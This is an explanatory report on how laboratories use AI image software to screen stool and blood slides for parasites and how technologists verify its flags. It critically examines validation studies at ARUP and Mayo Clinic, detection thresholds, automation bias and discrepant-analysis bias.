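# Human verification of AI screening for parasites in clinical microscopy

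## How AI screening of slides works and where people check it

Laboratories still diagnose many parasitic infections by microscope. A technologist spreads a little stool, urine or blood on a glass slide and searches it for worm eggs, larvae or single-celled organisms. In recent years, some laboratories have automated the search. A scanner photographs the slide, software marks objects that may be parasites, and a specialist accepts or rejects them. How well this check protects against the software's mistakes depends on what the specialist sees, which varies considerably between laboratories.

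### The slides, and why people miss things on them

The standard stool test is the ova and parasite examination (ova are eggs). A technologist examines a wet mount, a drop of concentrated stool suspension under a coverslip, for worm eggs, larvae and cysts, the dormant form of single-celled parasites (protozoa) such as *Giardia*. The test also includes a trichrome smear, a thin, permanently stained layer of stool that shows the active forms of protozoa as well. Many parts of the world do only the wet mount, according to Mathison, Knight and colleagues (2025) in *Detection of protozoan and helminth parasites in concentrated wet mounts of stool*. They built and tested software for wet mounts at ARUP Laboratories, a reference laboratory in Utah, with Techcyte, a company whose software several other laboratories have since tried.

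Programmes against intestinal worms in poorer countries use a different slide, the Kato-Katz smear, which the World Health Organization recommends. Preparing it takes little more than a small spatula and a template, according to *Mobile microscopy and telemedicine platform assisted by deep learning*. The template fixes the amount of stool, so a technician can use the egg count to measure how heavy the infection is. In *AI-supported versus manual microscopy of Kato-Katz smears*, a study in Kenya, von Bahr, Suutala and colleagues (2025) assumed each smear held 41.7 milligrams of stool, so one egg on the slide represents 24 eggs per gram. Glycerol breaks down hookworm eggs, so someone has to read the slide within 30 to 60 minutes.

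For malaria, the specimen is a blood film, a smear of stained blood. The work here also involves more than finding the parasite. *Diagnostic Procedures*, a collection of guides from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), includes instructions for preparing and staining the film and for calculating percent parasitaemia, the share of red blood cells that contain parasites.

In wealthy countries, almost all the slides that people check for parasites are negative. Mathison and colleagues put the share of positive stool specimens at 2 to 5 percent. On a busy day at Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, seven or eight people spend their whole shift at microscopes, says Pritt, who heads its parasitology laboratory, in the recorded talk *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Slide Scanning*. She says it takes about five minutes to rule out one negative trichrome smear, while a CDC laboratory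 handout specifies 15 to 20. Even at five minutes per slide, if 3 percent of slides are positive, a laboratory that reads 1,000 slides spends about 81 of its 83 hours on negative ones. For some parasites, Merck Manuals' *Collecting and Handling Specimens for Microscopic Diagnosis of Parasitic Infections* calls for several stools from the same patient, which adds to the number of slides to read.

Kirby and Arnaout (2025) point out in *What's not to learn?* that a single egg can signify disease, so one lapse of attention or one unsearched corner of a slide is enough for a false negative. Nobody re-reads most negative slides, so it is hard to know how often this happens. Mathison and colleagues gave three technologists the same infected stool at a series of dilutions, allowed about five minutes a slide, and then ran the software on scans of those slides. One technologist reported no eggs of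 the roundworm *Ascaris* on the undiluted slide, where the software detected 23. However, the experiment was small, with three readers and one specimen, and on two of the weaker dilutions a technologist reported *Ascaris* eggs where the software flagged none.

Tests for parasite DNA or proteins would avoid the need to search slides. *Detection of Intestinal Protozoa in the Clinical Laboratory* (McHardy, Wu and colleagues, 2014) described highly sensitive ones for *Giardia* and *Cryptosporidium*. But according to Kirby and Arnaout, most panels with US clearance cover only two to four common stool parasites and the broadest covers eight, so labs still need a microscope to find the others.

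### From the glass slide to the report

In the system Mathison and colleagues describe, a technologist prepares a wet mount by mixing 15 microlitres of concentrated stool with 20 microlitres of an iodine and glycerol solution and laying a 22 by 22 millimetre coverslip on top. The solution brings out the internal features of protozoa, stops the coverslip from moving and slows drying. Drying degrades the images, and it limits how many slides a laboratory can load. Rubio Maturana, Sulleiro and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of the Techcyte AI-based image analysis system for coproparasitological diagnosis* that a hospital laboratory in Barcelona testing Techcyte's software could load at most 15 slides before the last ones dried out.

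The drop is also very small, and software can't flag eggs that are left in the tube. The Barcelona team made ten slides from each of eight specimens with very few worms, and the software found eggs or larvae on a little under two thirds of the slides.

Before Mayo Clinic could scan trichrome smears, Pritt's laboratory had to spread the stool in a thinner layer, fix the coverslips permanently and replace barcode labels that might overhang the glass.

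ARUP's scanner photographs the central 20 by 20 millimetres of the coverslip in about six minutes, at 0.283 micrometres per pixel. This leaves out a border of about 17 percent of the coverslip's area, so neither the software nor anyone who looks only at the scan can see an egg there. A scan also loses depth, because it contains only the layers that the scanner recorded (two per slide in Barcelona), while a person at a microscope keeps adjusting the focus. ARUP accepted a scan if at least 11 of 14 test regions were in focus.

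The resulting image has about five billion pixels. The software cuts it into overlapping tiles, so that a large egg on a seam appears mostly whole in at least one of them. It then analyses each tile with a convolutional neural network, an image-recognition program that learns from labelled examples. ARUP's experts supplied boxes drawn around parasites, along with more than 38,000 examples of background and artefacts, which are other things on the slide that may look like parasites, such as pollen grains, plant cells or air bubbles. Older programs relied more on hand-picked features such as size, outline and texture. Inácio, Gomes and colleagues (2021) reviewed that work in *Automated Diagnostics*. They named debris and look-alike eggs as the main obstacles and called for cleaner slides.

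For every candidate, the network returns a box, a class (such as "*Trichuris* egg") and a confidence score that expresses how well the object matches the class. In *Validation of Digital Slide Scanning and a Convolutional Neural Network*, a Swiss validation of the Techcyte software, Büschlen, Rotzer and colleagues (2025) describe the scores as uncalibrated values from 0 to 1. This means that an object with a score of 0.9 does not necessarily have a 90% chance of belonging to the class it was given.

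ARUP's network makes millions of predictions per slide, so the laboratory flags only objects that score above a confidence threshold. With a lower threshold, the network misses fewer parasites but raises more false alarms. For each class of parasite, the ARUP team used slides held out of training to plot precision (the share of flags that are real parasites) against recall (the share of real parasites that are flagged) at every possible threshold. The team then chose thresholds with high recall, accepting some loss of precision. It also set separate thresholds for each make of scanner, because differences in brightness, colour and optics shifted the scores.

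The right detection threshold depends on whether a person will check the result. In Kenya, von Bahr and colleagues ran one set of algorithms with two sets of thresholds. When the software's result stood alone (autonomous AI), an object counted as an egg only if its egg score exceeded 0.9. When an expert was going to check the findings, the software passed on any object scoring above 0.5, along with objects it had classed as artefacts with low confidence. The Barcelona software was set to show as many objects as possible. Without review, it would have called 29 of 31 negative specimens positive. After an operator reviewed the flagged objects, negative agreement with ordinary microscopy (the share of microscopy-negative specimens that the new method also called negative) was 93.3 percent. Software set this way is useless without a reviewer, but the team found the artefacts easy to dismiss,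 with fewer than five per category.

After the AI screens a slide, the technologist reviews a gallery of small images of the flagged objects, grouped by class and sorted in descending order of confidence. In the Kenyan tool, the reviewer labelled each image as one of three kinds of worm egg, "none of the above", "artefact" or "unclear". A decision took about five seconds on average, and a whole smear about a minute. At Mayo Clinic, the technologist ticks the parasite identifications they agree with, and the result goes into the laboratory's information system.

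### Objects and slides

A patient's result is based on one or more whole slides, and software can do badly on individual objects but well on slides. ARUP's network flagged only 70 percent of individual *Blastocystis* (a common intestinal protozoan) in its test images, yet it detected the organism in 15 of 15 positive specimens. If the network has a 30 percent chance of missing each organism, and the misses are independent, it will miss all five organisms on a slide about once in 400 times (0.3 to the fifth power), but it will miss a single organism three times in ten. Ten of the 15 specimens had *Blastocystis* in large numbers, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well the network detects the light infections that a tired human reader would also miss.

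By contrast, a negative slide can look positive if just one of its thousands of bits of debris scores above the threshold. In Barcelona, a handful of artefacts per category could therefore make nearly every negative specimen look suspect.

At an intermediate level, Büschlen and colleagues separately counted whether the software named the right parasite on a slide it had correctly flagged. This matters less for safety, because a technologist can correct a wrong name by looking at the image on screen but has no such chance when the software flags nothing on a slide.

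### What the person does

In the most common arrangement, review of flagged objects, a person sees only the parts of the slide that the software marked. Ndum, Ali and colleagues (2026) used it on urine samples from Pemba, a Tanzanian island, in *Evaluation of six different tests for Schistosoma haematobium diagnosis*, and called it a "human-in-the-loop verification step". An operator sorted each candidate into eggs of the blood fluke *Schistosoma haematobium* or other material, and one accepted egg made the sample positive. They state that their accuracy figures are for the software and the operator together. The figures therefore describe expert-verified AI and do not establish how well the software would perform alone.

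*Evaluation of the AiDx Assist device for automated detection of Schistosoma eggs*, a study from Nigeria, compares a "semi-automated" mode, in which an expert examined the device's images and counted the eggs, with a "fully automated" mode, in which the algorithm counted them. Despite the second label, the operator still confirmed the algorithm's output at the end of each sample. Confirming a total is a much less thorough check than judging each object, but both could be called "human verification" in a summary.

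Some laboratories also examine positive slides under the microscope. In the Swiss study, done at the University of Bern, a technologist reviewed every marked region on screen, and a colleague with over 20 years' experience then verified all positive specimens by light microscopy. Mayo Clinic also pulls positive slides for manual review. This check protects patients from false positives and confirms which species is present. But Mathison and colleagues foresee that a scan may show a single egg that nobody can find at the microscope, and each laboratory then has to decide whether the image is sufficient proof. In their own study, they accepted the image where a second slide had too few organisms to find.

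In a full re-read, a person examines the whole slide regardless of what the software flagged. Validation studies normally do this. The Bern team had 208 routine specimens read both with the software and by microscopists who did not know its results. In daily work, a full re-read uses up most of the time that the software saves.

When a slide has no flags, or too few to matter, Bern's workflow allows for a quick review before a technologist confirms it as negative. Pritt says that her laboratory cut the time to call a slide negative from five minutes to between 15 and 30 seconds, but she does not show the data, and Mayo Clinic develops algorithms jointly with Techcyte. Nobody can search a whole slide in 15 seconds, so the technologist inspects the gallery instead. To find out what the software leaves out, a laboratory has to read a random sample of unflagged slides in full.

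### What review of flagged objects can do

Sensitivity is the share of infected slides that a method calls positive, and specificity is the share of uninfected slides that it calls negative. The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. Under review of flagged objects a slide counts as positive only if the software flags it and the reviewer then accepts a flag. If the two make their errors independently, it follows that

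combined sensitivity = software's sensitivity × reviewer's sensitivity

combined specificity = 1 − (software's false-positive rate × reviewer's false-positive rate)

To illustrate the size of these effects, suppose a laboratory scans 1,000 slides, of which 30 are infected. The software has 95 percent sensitivity and 94 percent specificity, and the reviewer has 98 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity.

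| Invented example | Slides | Software flags | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 30 | 28.5 | 27.9 |
| Not infected | 970 | 58.2 | 2.9 |
| All | 1,000 | 86.7 | 30.8 |

About 87 slides are flagged, and a third of them are truly positive. After review, the laboratory reports about 28 true positives and 3 false ones. Review raises combined specificity from 94 to 99.7 percent but lowers combined sensitivity from 95 to 93.1 percent, because the reviewer can reject a real egg but cannot add one that the AI missed. About 2 infections go unreported. The AI fails to flag about 1.5 of these, which even a perfect reviewer would miss, and the reviewer wrongly dismisses the other 0.5.

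AI screening saves a lot of labour. With Pritt's times, the 913 slides without flags take between four and eight hours, and the 87 flagged slides take about seven if each gets five minutes. Reading all 1,000 slides by hand would take 83 hours.

Lowering the threshold lets the software flag some of the infections it would otherwise miss. If its sensitivity rises to 98 percent and its specificity falls to 80 percent (again invented figures), the reviewer must check 223 flagged slides instead of 87. If the reviewer stays as accurate with two and a half times the work, the laboratory finds just under one more infection and reports 7 more false positives.

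At these rates, a spot check of negative slides is unlikely to find a missed infection. The 913 unflagged slides include 1.5 infected ones on average, so fully re-reading 100 of them would find an infection only about one time in six. A laboratory would need many such checks before finding no infections was good evidence that the AI misses few.

All of this assumes that the software and the reviewer make errors independently. There is good reason to doubt that, because a plant cell that looks enough like an egg to pass the software's threshold is also likely to fool a person. If all the reviewer's false positives fell on slides that the software had also flagged, the laboratory would report 48 or 49 false positives (5 percent of 970) instead of the 3 that the formula predicts. The number in real laboratories should fall between these figures, and the fact that operators in Barcelona easily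 dismissed most artefacts suggests it is closer to 3.

With real infections, shared difficulty can make a reviewer look excellent without testing them on hard eggs. Suppose the software fails to flag the same faint or half-decayed eggs that a reviewer would reject. The reviewer then sees only clear eggs and accepts nearly all of them, so combined sensitivity rises from 93.1 towards 95 percent. A full re-read would also find fewer of the missed infections than it would if the errors were independent. If the reader still catches 98 percent of infections on whole slides (a generous assumption), software and reader would both miss 0.1 percent of infections with independent errors, but 2 percent with complete overlap. Mathison and colleagues reported a case of this sort, a specimen with a few degraded, out-of-focus larvae of the worm *Strongyloides*. The software missed them, and the expert who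 found them remarked on how difficult they were to confirm.

The software also influences the reviewer's judgement more directly, because the gallery shows every object with a label already attached. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own reading or other evidence should overrule it. A technologist shows it by accepting a pollen grain as an egg because the software labels it one, or by signing off an unflagged slide although the patient's history suggests a worm infection. Experimenters can measure it by deliberately showing readers wrong outputs. Where it occurs, a reviewer's error rates on unlabelled images are too low to use in the formulas.

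## ARUP Laboratories: using AI to screen out negative stool slides

ARUP tests hundreds of stool specimens for parasites every day, nearly all of them negative. The laboratory began using Techcyte's software on trichrome smears in 2019 and extended it to wet mounts in March 2025. ARUP Laboratories (2025) says this made it the first laboratory in the world to apply AI screening to the whole ova and parasite examination.

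Mathison and colleagues built the wet-mount software to screen out negative slides, so that no one has to examine them under a microscope, and to propose positives for a person to confirm or reject. They reason that few people are still trained to find a cyst in stool debris, but that a competent microbiologist can recognise one when shown several good images of it. They may well be right, but neither of ARUP's two validation studies measured how often reviewers make mistakes.

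### What the technologists do

Mathison, Kohan and colleagues describe the routine for trichrome smears in *Detection of Intestinal Protozoa in Trichrome-Stained Stool Specimens* (2020). The scan takes four to five minutes, and a technologist then reviews the images for 30 seconds to three minutes. If the software has flagged nothing, or only obvious artefacts, the technologist records the slide as negative. If an object looks suspicious, the technologist takes the glass slide to a microscope, where a trained parasitologist makes the final identification. The early software sometimes confused one protozoan with another, such as *Dientamoeba* with *Giardia*, so the laboratory treated its label only as a reason to examine the object.

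ARUP Laboratories says that technologists today always check the specimens that the algorithm rates as likely negative, but it doesn't say whether they look at the glass slide or the screen. In 2020, they took a quick look at the images. ARUP also says that its staff's time at the microscope had halved even before the wet mounts were added, which would be hard to achieve if people still searched every negative slide under the microscope. Technologists therefore probably check the negatives on the screen.

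The laboratory has used some of the time it saved to add a second reader. One technologist confirms another's findings, and disagreements go to a senior technologist or the medical director. A second reader can catch a wrong species name or a wrongly dismissed flag, but can't find an unflagged egg by looking at the same gallery. Marc Couturier, who led the project, calls the staff "nearly infallible" in this verification, but ARUP gives no error counts for it.

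Couturier also says that the share of positive specimens has almost doubled since 2019. It is unclear how much the software contributed to this increase. ARUP doesn't publish the yearly figures, and the mix of patients may have shifted. The laboratory also added *Cyclospora*, a protozoan that used to need its own stain, to the trichrome software. The validation studies provide firmer evidence.

### The 2020 validation on trichrome smears

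Techcyte was involved in both validations. Two of the 2020 paper's authors worked for the company and held its stock. One of them, John Walker, also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which lists Techcyte among its authors' employers. ARUP Laboratories (2021) announced an investment in Techcyte as part of a $21 million funding round. Techcyte began as a startup to commercialise the discoveries of a then ARUP medical director, according to the University of Utah's *AI excels at detecting parasites in stool samples, study finds*. The organisation that built the software and the one that ruled on the disputed slides therefore both stood to gain from good results, although this doesn't make the numbers wrong.

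The trichrome study used 91 slides that ARUP had reported as positive and 125 that it had reported as negative. The positive slides consisted of ten for each class of protozoan (eleven for the larger *Entamoeba* species), ten with mixed infections and ten with blood cells. Positive agreement, the share of positive slides that were also positive by the new method, was 86 of 87 (printed as 98.88 percent). Negative agreement was 104 of 106 (98.11 percent). The one missed slide contained a few *Endolimax nana*, a small protozoan, which a person then found at the microscope.

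These figures describe the software and a technologist working together. The authors call their calculation unconventional but argue that figures for the software alone would misrepresent a tool that was never meant to be used alone. That is a reasonable way to evaluate a workflow, but the headline figures do not show how many false flags the technologist had to dismiss, or how accurately the technologist did so.

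Ten slides per class is also a very small sample. Software that missed one in four slides with a given parasite would still have about a 6 percent chance of detecting all ten. With several classes in the study, such a weakness could easily go unnoticed in one of them.

Four of the 91 positive slides and 19 of the 125 negative slides had failed or unacceptable scans, and the team left these out of the agreement figures. The usual cause was too little stool on the glass, which is common with watery diarrhoea. A laboratory that gets many such specimens will still need people to read them.

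### The 2025 study of wet mounts

For the wet mounts, ARUP trained the network on 30 classes of parasite. Experts labelled a first set of organisms by hand. An early version of the network then proposed more examples, which the experts accepted, relabelled or rejected, and the team repeated the cycle. When the network misclassified an artefact as a parasite, the team added the artefact to the training data as an example of background. By the end, the team had 38,339 examples of background and roughly 41,000 labelled parasites.

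To test the result, the team collected ten new specimens for each of 26 organisms, with five extra for *Blastocystis*, making 265 expected detections. It added 100 specimens that ARUP had reported as negative. Some of the parasites are so rare that the team had to dilute one positive specimen into several negative stools, so the ten specimens for such an organism did not always come from ten separate infections. The team used the supplying laboratory's reported result as the reference standard for each specimen. Before starting, it set a pass mark of 90 percent agreement for each organism.

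In the first comparison, the software detected 250 of the 265 expected organisms (94.3 percent) and classified 94 of the 100 negative specimens as negative. Five of the 15 misses were *Schistosoma japonicum*, a blood fluke, and four were *Chilomastix mesnili*, a harmless protozoan that is hard to tell from debris. Two were whipworm (*Trichuris*), and the other four were each a different organism. All the false alarms on the negative specimens were for protozoa, and none were for worm eggs.

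A slide counted as a true negative if the software flagged nothing on it, or flagged so little that nobody thought it needed manual examination. The 94 percent therefore includes some human judgement. A slide counted as a true positive once the software detected a parasite that was really there, so a reviewer who then dismissed that flag by mistake would not have affected the results.

The software also flagged at least one parasite that was absent from the original report on 103 scans. An expert checked these findings, usually by preparing and reading a fresh slide, and confirmed at least one of the unreported parasites on 84 of the scans.

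After these checks, the team recalculated agreement by organism, because so many specimens turned out to contain several. The new total was 472 detections out of 477, or 98.95 percent. ARUP Laboratories (2025) gave the figure as 98.6 percent in its press release announcing the study. The number of extra organisms also differs, with 193 in the body of the paper and 169 in the press release. Neither number matches the paper's two results tables, in which detections rise by 222. The discrepancies are too small to change the overall result, but they suggest the team counted the extra organisms in more than one way.

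Nearly half of that rise comes from *Blastocystis*, the larger *Entamoeba* species and a mixed class of small protozoa, many of which rarely or never cause disease. Detections of much more important parasites also rose, from 8 to 30 for whipworm and from 10 to 26 each for hookworm and *Giardia*.

Of the five remaining misses, three were *Chilomastix*, one was *Ascaris* and one was the specimen with degraded *Strongyloides* larvae. Mathison and colleagues acknowledge that the *Strongyloides* miss could have harmed a patient. They consider training the network on more degraded larvae, but warn that it might then flag plant fibres too. They weigh this miss against eight specimens in which the software detected *Strongyloides* that earlier microscopy had not reported.

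### Retesting the disagreements

Agreement rose from 94.3 to 98.95 percent after discrepant analysis. In this method, researchers compare a new test with an old one and, where the two disagree, use a further test to decide which was right. They then correct the old test's results and recalculate agreement.

There is good reason to do this when the new test is more sensitive than the old one, as ARUP's was. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) describes how many of the new test's positive results will then be real infections that the old test missed. Without a further check, each of these counts as an error by the new test.

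The trouble is that the further check covers only disagreements. When both tests miss an infection, they agree, so nobody looks again. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) works through an example with 220 patients:

| | New test positive | New test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Old test positive | 40 | 4 |
| Old test negative | 5 | 171 |

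Positive agreement is 40 out of 44, or 90.9 percent. An error-free third test then settles the nine disagreements. It finds the disease in all five patients who were positive only on the new test, but in only one of the four who were positive only on the old test. After this correction, positive agreement is 45 out of 46, or 97.8 percent. However, 51 of the 220 patients have the disease rather than 46, because both tests missed six and one patient who was positive on both is healthy. The new test found 44 of the 51, or 86.3 percent, so the correction moved the estimate further from the truth.

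This procedure can only raise overall agreement, because a retest can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Even settling the nine cases by coin toss would raise it from 95.9 to about 98 percent on average. For sensitivity and specificity, *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) found that the bias is usually upward and that its size depends on how accurate the tests are.

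ARUP's expert was much more accurate than chance. A clear image of a whipworm egg is strong evidence of whipworm, so it seems safe to conclude that the software found many real parasites that the original reports had left out. The FDA accepts that a sound third test can show which of two methods is right more often, but it objects to calculating a new agreement figure from the corrected results and asks researchers to report the original table. Mathison and colleagues published theirs, so readers can see the effect of the correction.

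The percentage rose partly because each confirmed extra organism added one to both the detections and the total, making the misses a smaller share of the total. If all 15 original misses had stood, the 472 detections would have been 96.9 percent of the new total. The rest of the rise came from removing misses. For example, detections of *Schistosoma japonicum* went from 5 of 10 to 9 of 9 after the team reclassified specimens and tested some new ones.

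The 477 do not include any organism that both the original laboratory and the software missed. Adding such organisms could only lower the 98.95 percent. To estimate how many there are, an expert would have had to search fresh slides from a random sample of the specimens for which neither had reported any organisms.

For a laboratory that wants to know how many infections the system will find, 94.3 percent is probably the better guide. The original laboratories had identified those 265 organisms without the software's help, so the software did not affect which organisms were in the test. The figure may still be too high if the infections people had found were the easier ones, or too low if an old report was wrong.

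The comparison also puts the original laboratories at a disadvantage. Some specimens came from abroad, where a laboratory may have looked only for one parasite, such as *Schistosoma*, as part of a particular programme. Mathison and colleagues say they can't be sure every unexpected organism was new to the people who supplied the stool. Each laboratory had also examined a different drop of stool from the one ARUP scanned, so some of the extra organisms may not have been on the earlier slide.

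### Eggs that were not on the scan

The study's definition of a false negative favored the software. It counted a miss only if the software failed to detect a parasite that a person then found on the same digital scan. If an expected organism was not visible on the scan but was found under the microscope on a fresh slide, the team prepared and scanned another slide. This rule applied to two whipworm specimens that the software missed at first. Nobody could find an egg on either scan, and the final table lists whipworm detection as 30 of 30.

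This is a fair way to test the network, which can't detect parasites that are not in the image. But an accurate result for the patient depends on every step from the stool sample to the report, and the scan covers only the central 83 percent of the coverslip. Mathison and colleagues write that in ordinary practice a technologist reads the whole coverslip.

If the eggs lie evenly across the slide, a single egg has a 17 percent chance of falling in the unscanned border. The chance that two eggs both fall there is 3 percent, and the chance that five all do is negligible. The border matters mostly for very light infections, which are also where AI is supposed to have its greatest advantage. ARUP Laboratories nevertheless writes that the scanner "can perfectly scan the entire slide each time" and contrasts this with a technologist who misses a sliver.

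The comparison is more even for trichrome smears. A technologist reviews at least 100 microscope fields rather than the whole smear, and ARUP chose a scan area of 3.8 by 10.2 millimetres to match that amount.

An egg can also be inside the scanned area but out of focus. In either case, someone has to put the glass slide under a microscope to find it.

### Three technologists against the software

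Both studies also tested how far an infected stool could be diluted before the parasites went undetected. In 2020, ARUP made four dilution series from a stool containing *Giardia* and *Blastocystis*. The technologists found nothing beyond a dilution of 1:8, while the software still detected at least one of the two species at 1:256 in all four series. The paper's abstract describes this as fivefold greater sensitivity, but it is five doublings, or about 32-fold. One of the technologists had less than a month's experience and found nothing even in the undiluted stool. The scanner and the technologists worked from separate slides, so chance differences between slides had some effect on the results.

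The 2025 test removed that last problem, because the software analysed the same slides that the three technologists had read. ARUP used a stool with whipworm, *Ascaris*, the harmless protozoan *Entamoeba coli* and a few hookworm eggs, and diluted it in ten steps to 1:512. The technologists, who had about eight years, about four years and less than one year of experience, each read eleven slides in random order. Counting up the published results for the 33 slides gives:

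| Parasite | Both detected it | Only the software | Only the technologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Entamoeba coli* | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Whipworm | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| *Ascaris* | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Hookworm | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 39 | 30 | 4 |

The software made 69 detections, compared with the technologists' 43. It detected all four parasites in every undiluted sample, but none of the three technologists found hookworm in those samples. The stool contained very few hookworm eggs, and the software flagged only two to four on each undiluted slide.

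But technologists reported parasites four times when the software did not. One reported a single *Ascaris* egg at 1:32, and another reported *Ascaris* at 1:64, whipworm at 1:64 and *Entamoeba coli* at 1:128. Mathison and colleagues searched the scans for the reported eggs and found none. They suggest that the eggs lay outside the scanned area or were out of focus. The technologist may also have been mistaken. Three of the four reports came from the least experienced of the three technologists, who marked two of them only as "possible". If the eggs were real, a person saw parasites that the software did not report on the same slide, but the main study's definition would not have counted any of them as a false negative.

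The test does not show what a reviewer would have done with the 30 detections that only the software made. The case for having a less specialised person review the images depends on that person seeing several examples of the same organism, but more than half of these detections rested on a single flagged object. In two of the three series, the software mislabelled the only whipworm egg at 1:8 as a different worm, *Paracapillaria philippinensis*, so a technologist would have had to recognise the egg and correct its label from one picture.

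## Routine use in US laboratories and the rules on human checking

Other US laboratories have since adopted Techcyte's software for patients' stool specimens, and Mayo Clinic has published the most about daily use. Its parasitology laboratory introduced the software in May 2023 with two "super users" and then extended it to the rest of the staff. Pritt described the results in a Techcyte-sponsored webinar, and Carpenter (2024) reported her figures in the magazine *CAP Today*.

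Mayo uses the software on the trichrome smear, according to *Ova and parasite*, a Mayo Clinic Laboratories page for clients. That leaves the wet mount for a technologist to read as usual, so the time savings below apply to only one of the two slides in each examination.

### Mayo Clinic before and after

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading time per trichrome smear | 4 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
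| Reading time for a clearly negative smear | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Time from specimen to result | about 2 weeks at worst | about 2 days |
| Positive specimens, August to April | 3.97% | 5.28% |
| Mental demand, in a staff survey | under 60% | about 65% |

The two "before" reading times are inconsistent. About 90 percent of smears are clearly negative, and if each took five minutes to read, the average for all smears must have been at least 4.5 minutes. The "after" times are consistent and imply that each remaining smear takes about ten minutes. If so, technologists now spend roughly 70 percent of their reading time on the roughly 10 percent of smears that are positive or doubtful. Pritt wanted the software to do this so that her most skilled staff could concentrate on the slides that need their skill.

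The rise in positive specimens is harder to interpret. False alarms from the software are an unlikely explanation, because technologists confirm positives at the microscope. But the rate had also risen in the year before the software was introduced, from 3.07 to 3.97 percent. That relative increase of 29 percent is close to the 33 percent in the year after, so something besides AI was probably raising the rate.

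One possible explanation is a change in how the laboratory makes its smears. When it began making them thinner for the scanner, it also switched to concentrated stool, and its own comparison showed that the new smears were more sensitive even when people read them. Another is that doctors began testing different patients. Mayo Clinic Laboratories listed the examination under a general name in March 2023 (*Test Status*, 2023) but had renamed it "Ova and Parasite, Travel History or Immunocompromised" by August. If the new name discouraged doctors from ordering the test for ordinary diarrhoea, a larger share of the remaining patients would have had parasites.

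It would also help to know which parasites account for the increase, because many intestinal protozoa are harmless. ARUP has published a breakdown for worms in *Diagnosing helminth infections in a large reference laboratory in the United States* (Anderson, Couturier and colleagues, 2026), which compares the six months before and after ARUP extended the software to wet mounts. The number of patients with worms rose from 29 to 104, but pinworm accounted for 53 of the 75 extra patients and was the only worm whose rate rose significantly.

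Mayo's turnaround time improved, but from an unusually bad starting point. After the pandemic, some laboratories stopped doing the examination and sent their specimens to Mayo. According to Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *Test Status* (2022), Mayo ran out of capacity in July 2022 and stopped taking orders. *Test Update 813* (2022), a notice from the University of Michigan's laboratory service, MLabs, records that requests went instead to ARUP, where the same software was already screening trichrome smears.

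The software didn't end the capacity shortages. Three months after the launch, Mayo announced another delay, which Mayo Clinic Laboratories declared resolved two weeks later. Carpenter's article put the turnaround at a steady two days in 2024, but the current catalogue entry, Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *Ova and Parasite, Travel History or Immunocompromised, Feces*, lists four to six days. During the national *Cyclospora* outbreak in August 2026, the wait grew to about 18 days, according to Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *Test Delay* (2026). The outbreak overwhelmed other laboratories too, and the University of Michigan suspended its full examination altogether, according to MLabs' *Test Down* (2026). Reading one slide faster does little to speed up the other steps, such as preparing the slides and reading the wet mount.

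Mayo surveyed its staff in October 2022 and again a year later. In the second survey, they reported less physical demand, time pressure and ergonomic strain, and more job satisfaction. Carpenter doesn't report how many people answered, and the first survey took place during the backlog, when staff had other reasons to be unhappy. Only mental demand got worse, which Pritt attributes to learning a new system. Judging one suspicious object after another may also be more tiring than searching mostly empty slides. A later survey could distinguish the two explanations.

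### Who confirms what

A Mayo technologist who sees nothing suspicious in the software's images may report the smear as negative without checking it under a microscope. Technologists examine positive and questionable smears under the microscope. Mathison (2025) showed in a lecture, *Applications for AI in the Clinical Parasitology Lab*, that ARUP's technologists also report negatives from the images. In both laboratories, a person looks at every case, but nobody routinely searches the glass slide when the images look clean.

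The two laboratories differ in how they can confirm a positive. A trichrome smear is permanent, so the reviewer at Mayo can return to the same object that the software flagged. ARUP confirms wet-mount findings on a freshly prepared slide, which may contain no eggs if the infection is light. Anderson and colleagues report nine specimens in which the software flagged a single egg or larva and nobody could find another at the microscope. The technical director confirmed these results from the image alone. Requiring confirmation under the microscope would have turned all nine negative, but accepting the image makes each result depend on one photograph and one person's judgement of it.

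Mayo periodically reviews some of the specimens that the system called negative. "They're always negative," Pritt says, and to her knowledge the system has never missed a positive. It is hard to know how reassuring this is without the number of specimens reviewed. A laboratory would have to re-read about 1,800 of its unflagged slides in full, and find no infections, to be 95 percent confident that infections are no more common among all its unflagged slides than in the invented example of 1,000 slides.

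Mayo also runs four control slides a day. Two positives and a negative go through staining and coverslipping with the patients' slides. The fourth is an already stained slide with a known quantity of *Giardia*, which the laboratory scans to see whether the software's count stays within its usual range. A sudden drop would reveal a faulty scanner or a change in the algorithm. These controls test only the equipment, so a reviewer who has begun to dismiss real parasites too quickly could go unnoticed.

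ARUP tests its reviewers directly. According to Mathison's lecture, new employees must first be competent at the ordinary microscope, and then they review an unlabelled mixture of positive and negative scans. Anyone who misses organisms goes over the scans with the education coordinator, and anyone who misses several takes a second test. Every quarter, the laboratory tests staff on traditional identification and on recognising parasites in the AI's images. ARUP has not published the results, which would approximate the reviewer error rates missing from the validation studies. However, people who know they are being tested may be more careful than they are on a busy morning when 95 percent of the scans are negative.

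### Mayo's study of 142 specimens

Before putting the software into use, Mayo had technologists read slides from 142 specimens with it and compared the results with conventional microscopy. *Clinical Detection of Intestinal Protozoa in Digitized Modified Trichrome-Stained Stool Specimens* (Morris, Pritt and Norgan, 2023), a conference abstract, reports that conventional microscopy found parasites in 82 specimens and the software-assisted method in 83. Positive agreement was 98.7 percent and negative agreement was 98.3 percent.

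It is unclear from these numbers whether the new method missed any positive specimens. Negative agreement of 98.3 percent means that 59 of the 60 negatives stayed negative and one became positive, which a repeat examination confirmed as a real infection. If the total then rose from 82 to 83, the new method must have found all 82 original positives, and positive agreement should be 100 percent. The reported 98.7 percent suggests that it missed one. The difference is only one specimen, but a missed positive is the most serious error for a method that screens out negatives.

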